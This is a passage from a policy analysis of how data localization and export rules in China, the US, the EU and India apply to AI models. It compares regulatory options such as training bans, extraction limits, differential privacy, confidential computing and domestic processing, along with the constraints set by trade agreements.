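The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* criticizes how the Berlin commissioner proceeded, noting that the notices used a law designed for illegal online content. It questions whether Apple and Google should have to settle complex data protection disputes, and warns that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

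Banning DeepSeek's app would not ban its models, because the Chinese developer has published the weights of several of them. When a company in Berlin runs these models on its own computers, its customers' data stay in Germany and nothing is sent to China.

### Remote access as export from China

China's definition of a data export does not require an exporter and a recipient with separate legal roles. Duan, Cai and colleagues explain that the 2022 guidelines from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, also cover data that stay in China but that people or organisations abroad can access.

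The wording of the clause on such access fits a chatbot quite well. Mondaq prints the Chinese text with an English translation, in which people overseas "can access, retrieve, download and export" the data. The first Chinese verb, *chaxun*, also means to query or look something up, and Simmons & Simmons' *Guidelines on Chinese Data Export Security Assessment* translates it as "search". As in the American rule, it is enough that someone abroad can get the data.

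Suppose a hospital in Shanghai trains a model on patients' records and lets a university in Singapore query it. If the model can reveal the records, the hospital is probably exporting them, whether or not the university pays. The hospital might need a security assessment by the CAC or a standard contract, depending on the type and amount of data. But the guidelines refer to data "stored in China", so the hospital could argue that the model does not store the records. The American department avoided that argument by focusing on what subscribers can obtain.

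One participant in the American consultation complained that the bulk thresholds copied China's approach. The Department of Justice replied that American law permits exports by default and restricts a few, whereas Chinese law does the reverse. The CAC has also described its own rules as narrow. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) summarises CAC guidance that data can leave China freely if they are neither personal nor "important", the legal term for data that could affect national security or the public interest.

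### What a test based on access catches and misses

The table compares the tests for a model that can disclose the health records of 20,000 people. The developer is in the country whose law applies, and the foreign party is an unrelated company in China. Under the GDPR, a transfer is legal if the developer provides the necessary safeguards.

| What happens | Ban on foreign storage | US rule | GDPR |
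|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company pays to query the model at home | No breach until it saves an answer | Prohibited | Transfer |
| It buys a copy of the weights | Breach | Prohibited | Transfer |
| It stores encrypted weights for the developer and has no key | Probably a breach | Allowed with security measures | Unclear since *EDPS v SRB* |
| The developer runs the weights on its own server in China | Breach | Allowed if no covered person has access | No transfer |
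| The developer publishes the weights for free | Breach if the publication leads to copies abroad | Possibly outside the rule | Unclear |

A test based on access covers foreign customers who query a model hosted inside the country, which a storage ban does not. It also lets an inspector try to prove a breach by buying a subscription and extracting a record, without examining the provider's servers or persuading a court that the model's weights contain a medical file.

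But how well such a test works depends on whom it bars from access. The American rule classifies people by where they live and who owns their company. A Shanghai resident visiting New York counts as a US person during the visit, unless the government has individually designated them. That visitor could legally buy a subscription to the chatbot, as long as nobody arranged the trip to evade the rule.

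The rule's thresholds create another gap. The department calculated that if 50 American companies each gave the same covered person genetic data on 99 people, that person could get data on nearly 5,000 Americans without any company exceeding the limit. Fifty models, each trained on an amount of data below the limit, could leak data in the same way. The rule also covers only transactions, so it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights.

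Localization laws also have aims, such as letting RBI inspect payment data or letting a regulator enforce deletion, that do not depend on keeping foreigners out. An access test does little to advance these aims.

A foreign company can also keep its access to data after the reasons for granting it no longer apply. Suppose an American developer licenses its health model to an Irish company with no ties to any country of concern, and sends it the weights. The contract forbids the Irish company to resell the data to a covered person. Three years later, a Chinese company buys the Irish one and gains control of the weights, which can reveal American patients' records. The promise not to resell data may not cover the sale of the whole company. A ban on foreign storage would have prevented this, because there would have been no copy in Ireland to acquire.

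## Which rules would still work when the processor is an AI model?

A government that permits foreign processing can still account for what a model retains. It could forbid training on the data, limit how much anyone can extract from a model, require differential privacy, or control who can read the data, wherever those people are. If none of these seems workable, it can require processing as well as storage to take place within the country. India could add any of these requirements to its rule on payment data in a sentence or two, or decide that the present wording is good enough.

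### The case for changing nothing

Most people use language models by sending them queries, which doesn't change the model's weights. The prompt may remain in a log or cache, but India's deadline already applies to those copies. A company can also contractually forbid its provider from training on the data, and has good reason to, because RBI holds it responsible for its vendors. Even if one complaint ends up in a very large training set, the experiments suggest that nobody is likely to extract it from the model.

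A new definition of storage could also cause trouble. If RBI declared that weights store whatever anyone can extract from them, companies would have to determine whether a foreign model they only query already holds payment data from another source, and they have no way to find out. RBI could settle the doubtful cases more simply by adding an answer to its FAQ.

This is convincing for queries but not for fine-tuning, where the company wants the weights to change, so a contract against training is no use to it. Contracts also bind only the provider, and a court can still order it to keep data, as an American court did with OpenAI's customer logs. In its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), a rule on exports of military technical data, the Department of State refused to accept a cloud provider's contractual assurances about storage as enough to protect its customers, citing national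 security and foreign policy.

### Forbid training and set a deadline

The smallest change would write the contract's terms into the rule:

> An operator may send payment data abroad for processing if the processor does not use the data, or anything derived from it, to change a model's weights, and deletes every copy, including logs and caches, within 24 hours of receiving the data.

Counting the time limit from when the provider receives the data would make clear when it starts for a payment made weeks earlier. Without the words "anything derived from them", a provider could delete a complaint and still train on the model's answer, which may repeat the customer's name.

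An auditor can compare hashes of the weights before and after, but that covers only the model that processed the data, and the provider may be training its next one. Planted secrets would help detect whether the data was used in that training. Suppose the company sends 50 invented complaints through the service, each with a random 12-digit account number, and the auditor later tests the provider's new model. A model that wasn't trained on the complaints would have a one in 100 chance of ranking any given number in the top 1% of candidates. The probability that ten of the 50 would rank that high by chance is less than one in 10 billion. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the complaints weren't used, since models rarely memorize text that appears only once in their training data.

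The company could no longer fine-tune models abroad. It also could not use models whose providers insist on keeping prompts for 30 days, unless the provider can keep them in India.

### Set a limit on extraction

RBI could instead allow training abroad and define when the result counts as storage:

> A model's weights store an item of payment data if the model produces it in at least one of every 1,000 attempts and at least 100 times as often as a comparable model trained without it.

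This would quantify Lemley and Cooper's idea that extraction must be straightforward. For a random ten-digit account number, only the first condition matters, because a comparable model would guess it once in 10 billion attempts. For a four-digit code, which anyone can guess once in 10,000 attempts, the second condition raises the threshold to one in 100. An amount that a comparable model would guess once in 50 attempts could never qualify, even if the trained model produced it every time, so RBI might want a lower multiple for such items.

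The auditors that India already requires could run the test. They would need both the weights and the original records, so one of the two would have to be sent across the border. Sending the records abroad again is foreign processing with its own deadline. Sending the weights to India avoids that but exposes what may be the provider's most valuable file. A provider would have less reason to object if the file were a small adapter for a public model.

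The calculation takes little computing power, because software can compute the probability of a known text in one pass. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token. Testing 10 million records of 100 tokens each on a model with 8 billion weights would therefore take 16 quintillion operations, or about a day's work for a processor that performs 200 trillion a second. However, the result holds only for the prompts the auditor chose. Someone may find a better prompt a year later, and an unchanged model that had passed would then fail, so the rule would need repeat tests and a grace period.

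Many financial companies in India are poorly prepared for this. In a survey for RBI's committee on AI in finance, only 18% of the 127 institutions that used AI kept audit logs, and 14% carried out regular audits.

### Require differential privacy

An extraction test looks for data after training. Differential privacy limits in advance what the weights can reveal:

> An operator may train a model abroad on payment data if the training is differentially private for each customer, with a total *ε* of at most 2 a year and a *δ* of at most one in a billion.

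The clause has to specify a total *ε* because the values from separate training runs add up. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on each day's payments for a week, with *ε* = 2 every day. For a customer who pays daily, the combined guarantee weakens to *ε* = 14, which would allow training to raise the chance of guessing a random nine-digit number from one in a billion to 0.12%.

An extraction test can reveal a problem, but an auditor can confirm the guarantee only by checking the training code and its records to see that the software clipped each customer's contribution and added enough noise. Meeting the guarantee also makes the model less accurate, as Noor and colleagues' experiments showed. As drafted, the clause protects customers but not shops.

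Regulators sometimes accept a mathematical standard in place of a rule about location. The Department of State accepts encryption of a stated strength for arms data, but it rejected a proposal to accept tokenization (here, replacing words or pictures with random codes) because no recognised body had set a minimum standard for it. RBI would need a comparable standard for differential privacy that its auditors could apply.

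### Control who can read the data

A rule could ignore where the data are and restrict who can read them:

> An operator may store and process payment data anywhere if no one outside India can read the data or obtain it from a model. The operator must give the Reserve Bank full access at all times.

The US rule on bulk data takes a similar approach, but only against people and companies with ties to six countries. Ordinary encryption isn't enough to keep a foreign provider's staff from reading a prompt, because the provider has to decrypt it to run the model.

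Confidential computing is meant to solve this. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts the memory that belongs to it, so that neither the operating system nor the data centre's employees can read what is inside. Before sending anything, the customer uses remote attestation to check what is running there:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
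2. When the provider starts the service, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads into the protected area.
3. The payment company sends a random number, so that nobody can reply with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the random number and a new public key, whose private half stays in the protected area.
5. The company verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of a program its auditor has examined.
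6. If they match, the company encrypts the customer's file with the new key and sends it. The software decrypts the file inside the protected area, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

An auditor in Mumbai would then have evidence from the chip and would not have to rely entirely on the provider's word. But the hash shows only which program is running, so attestation will still succeed if the approved program logs prompts. Researchers have also inferred protected data from timing, power use and patterns of memory access. Someone with physical access to the machine can attempt more attacks, which matters if the government fears a foreign state that can enter the data centre. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge reports, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

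The approach also prevents employees from reviewing prompts for misuse, so some providers may not offer it for their most capable models. But it would let a company fine-tune a model abroad and let the weights leave the protected area only in encrypted form, with the key in India. The encrypted file might still count as stored payment data under the current Indian rule, but nobody abroad could read it.

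### Encrypted arms data

American arms export law already permits storage abroad without permitting readable use there, which is almost the opposite of India's rule. Under section 120.54 of the regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sending or storing technical data abroad is not an export if:

- the data are unclassified;
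- end-to-end encryption protects them, at a strength at least comparable to 128-bit AES, a common standard;
- nobody intentionally sends them to, or stores them in, a country on a list of prohibited destinations, or sends them from one.

End-to-end encryption means that data stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, who may also be the sender, and that no third party receives the means to decrypt them. An American supplier may therefore keep encrypted drawings of a missile part on a server in Ireland. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules for most other technology, has a similar exception.

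If the supplier asks a language model on the Irish server about the drawings, the exception no longer applies. An ordinary provider would have to decrypt the drawings to answer, and the Department of State then regards the original transmission as an export that needed approval. Companies had asked the department to allow decryption along the way for virus scans and spell-checking, but it refused and required the data to stay continuously encrypted outside an authorised security boundary.

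Confidential computing would probably not help, even though no third party gets the key, because the department also treats causing the data to be unencrypted outside the United States as an export. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data while they stay encrypted, would fit the rule's text better but is still far too slow for routine use with large models. Even plain storage requires care, because true end-to-end encryption is "probably more difficult than you'd think" to set up, according to Ryan Heidorn, a compliance specialist quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carve-Out* (2020).

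An Indian version of this exception would let payment companies keep encrypted backups in Singapore, which they cannot do now. It would not help a company that wants to process a complaint with a foreign AI model.

### Require processing at home

The remaining option gives up foreign processing, perhaps with a way out:

An operator must store and process payment data in India, including when it runs or trains a model. The Reserve Bank may allow foreign processing if no adequate service is available in India.

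Indonesia's localization rule has a similar exception. The OECD notes that companies may be exempt if the storage technology is not available in the country, under criteria that a government authority sets. For AI, a regulator would have to decide whether a somewhat worse domestic model is adequate.

The technical check is simple for an operator's own systems, since an auditor can inspect the machines and block connections abroad. The cost is harder to judge. Businesses surveyed in 2022 expected a ban on transfers to cost them far more than local storage alone, but their estimates were not specific to AI. Running a model for a narrow task need not be expensive. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 224 trillion operations to read the 1,600-token prompt from the Pune dispute. One processor performing 200 trillion operations a second could read 10,000 such prompts in roughly three hours,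 though writing the answers takes longer.

Access to suitable models may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI, for example, does not guarantee inference in India, so a company might have to run an open-weight model itself. Institutions told RBI's committee that high costs and a lack of computing power and skilled staff were holding them back. The committee saw promise in small, single-task models and in fine-tuning open-weight models. It also warned that relying on foreign providers for core financial models could expose systemic vulnerabilities.

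Security is a weak argument for this option. *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) examined how a ban on transferring personal data would affect the controls in ISO 27002, a widely used security standard, and concluded that it would impair 13 of the 14. For example, if Europe and India both imposed such a ban, no single security team could see an attack on a company's systems in both places. A ban would also cut companies off from foreign security services, a market worth roughly $300 billion a year. The paper analyzed what such bans would obstruct and did not count breaches. Because it considered bans on all transfers, its findings count against processing at home much more than against rules that still let data leave the country.

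### Which aims each rule serves

| Rule | Supervisors' access | Protection from foreign authorities | Enforceable deletion | Domestic industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, 24-hour limit | Only if a copy stays at home | Partial: the data are readable during processing | Good, if the provider complies | Little effect |
| Extraction limit | None by itself | Covers weights, not prompts or training files | Good for whatever the tests find | Little effect |
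| Differential privacy | None by itself | Covers weights, not prompts or training files | Reduces the need for it in weights | Little effect |
| Control of readers | Good, if the rule demands it | Strong, if the chips are secure | Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless | None |
| Processing at home | Good | Strong against seizure, weaker against hacking | Good, except from weights | Helps data centres, raises costs for other firms |

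The extraction and privacy limits cover only a model's weights, so a government would also need to set a deadline for deleting ordinary copies of the data. Even processing the data at home does not make unlearning easier, though a regulator can order a company in its jurisdiction to destroy a model.

### What trade agreements allow

India belongs to neither the USMCA (the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada) nor the CPTPP (a trade agreement among countries including Japan, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom). A member of either that copied India's rule could break its commitments under that agreement.

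The USMCA's digital chapter, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), defines a computing facility as a server or storage device "for processing or storing information for commercial use". The CPTPP's definition, in the Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*, is nearly identical. Both agreements, with different exceptions, bar members from requiring foreign companies to use or locate such facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there. The USMCA has separate terms for finance, set out in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*.

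| Chapter | Whom it protects | When a member may require local computers |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, digital trade | Foreign companies outside finance | Only under the agreement's general exceptions, such as public morals |
| USMCA, financial services | Foreign-owned financial institutions and regulated suppliers across the border | If supervisors lack full access to the data abroad |
| CPTPP, electronic commerce | Foreign companies outside finance | For a legitimate public policy objective, and no more than it requires |

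Letting companies process data abroad doesn't make a rule that they store it at home permissible, because the definitions cover both storing and processing, and the companies still need a local storage device. A duty to delete foreign copies within 24 hours is easier to defend if the law doesn't also require companies to keep a copy at home. The duty is then a restriction on transfers, which the USMCA permits where necessary for a legitimate public policy objective.

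The exception does not cover a measure that treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border, in a way that puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. If Mexico required differential privacy from American companies that train models on Mexican data but not from Mexican companies that do the same, the exception would probably not cover the rule. Mexico could avoid this by applying the same requirement to training at home.

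In finance, the USMCA forbids members from requiring companies to use local computers as long as supervisors have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the data abroad. If supervisors lose that access, the member should, where practicable, give the company a chance to restore it before requiring local computers. This gives supervisors the access RBI said it wanted in 2018 without banning foreign storage. Members may also act for prudential reasons, and Global Affairs Canada's *Financial services chapter summary* lists the power to require prior authorisation among the safeguards for regulators.

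Payment networks are a disputed case. The finance chapter's definition excludes the servers of systems that clear, settle or record payments among several institutions, so a member could argue that it may localize a card network's data. The think tank ITIF (2021), however, said that a Mexican proposal on payment data breached both the letter and the spirit of the agreement.

Inspecting a model can also conflict with the USMCA, which bars members from demanding source code as a condition for selling or using software. An extraction test is probably allowed, because a model's weights are numbers, not source code. But an auditor has to read the training code to verify differential privacy. The agreement lets a regulatory body require code for a specific investigation or inspection, but a standing duty to give it to private auditors would be riskier.

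The two agreements probably don't apply to rules for public bodies, like British Columbia's, because both exclude government procurement and information that governments hold. Canada has raised the idea of a "sovereign cloud" for government data on that basis, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*.

Critics consider the American model too restrictive. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) argue that it conflicts with existing American laws, such as California's requirement to store certain medical information within the state. Some of their other examples are weaker. Defence contractors' duty to keep government data on American soil falls under the exclusion for public bodies. Montana bans storing genetic data in countries under US sanctions but allows it anywhere else, so its law restricts transfers without requiring a local server.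 Rangel and colleagues also point out that recent American deals with Malaysia and Cambodia oblige those countries, but not the United States, to let data flow freely.

Some groups want to extend these agreements to AI. PECC (2025), a Pacific economic forum, proposed widening the CPTPP's chapter to cover cloud computing and AI governance. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the idea, reports in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* that industry lobbyists want the same for the USMCA.

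### India's new data rules

India adopted general data protection rules in November 2025, and most of them take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. Rule 13(4) of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* will require companies that the government has designated as significant to keep in India any personal data the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with the traffic data about its movement. If the government specified health records, a large hospital chain could train a model on them in Chennai and send the weights to Singapore. The rule does not state whether a model that can reproduce the records counts as a copy of them.

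Another provision comes closer to controlling who can read the data. According to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, companies will have to meet government requirements before they transfer personal data abroad or make it available to a foreign state or a body under that state's control.

The rules also complicate the 24-hour deadline. Companies will have to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, including when a contractor does the processing. In the ministry's example, a company must ensure that its cloud provider "also retains the data and associated logs." An American company that runs a model for an Indian payment firm would then have to keep the customer's file for at least a year but delete it from its foreign computers within a day. It can obey both rules by keeping the file and the logs on a server in India.

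A proposal from RBI's committee could also send data abroad. The committee wants a shared, publicly governed store of financial data for developing AI, with anonymisation and other privacy technology to protect personal and confidential information. It adds that India could require developers to open-source any models that use public data. Anyone in the world could then download the weights, so if the privacy protection failed, whatever the models had memorized would be on computers in other countries within hours.
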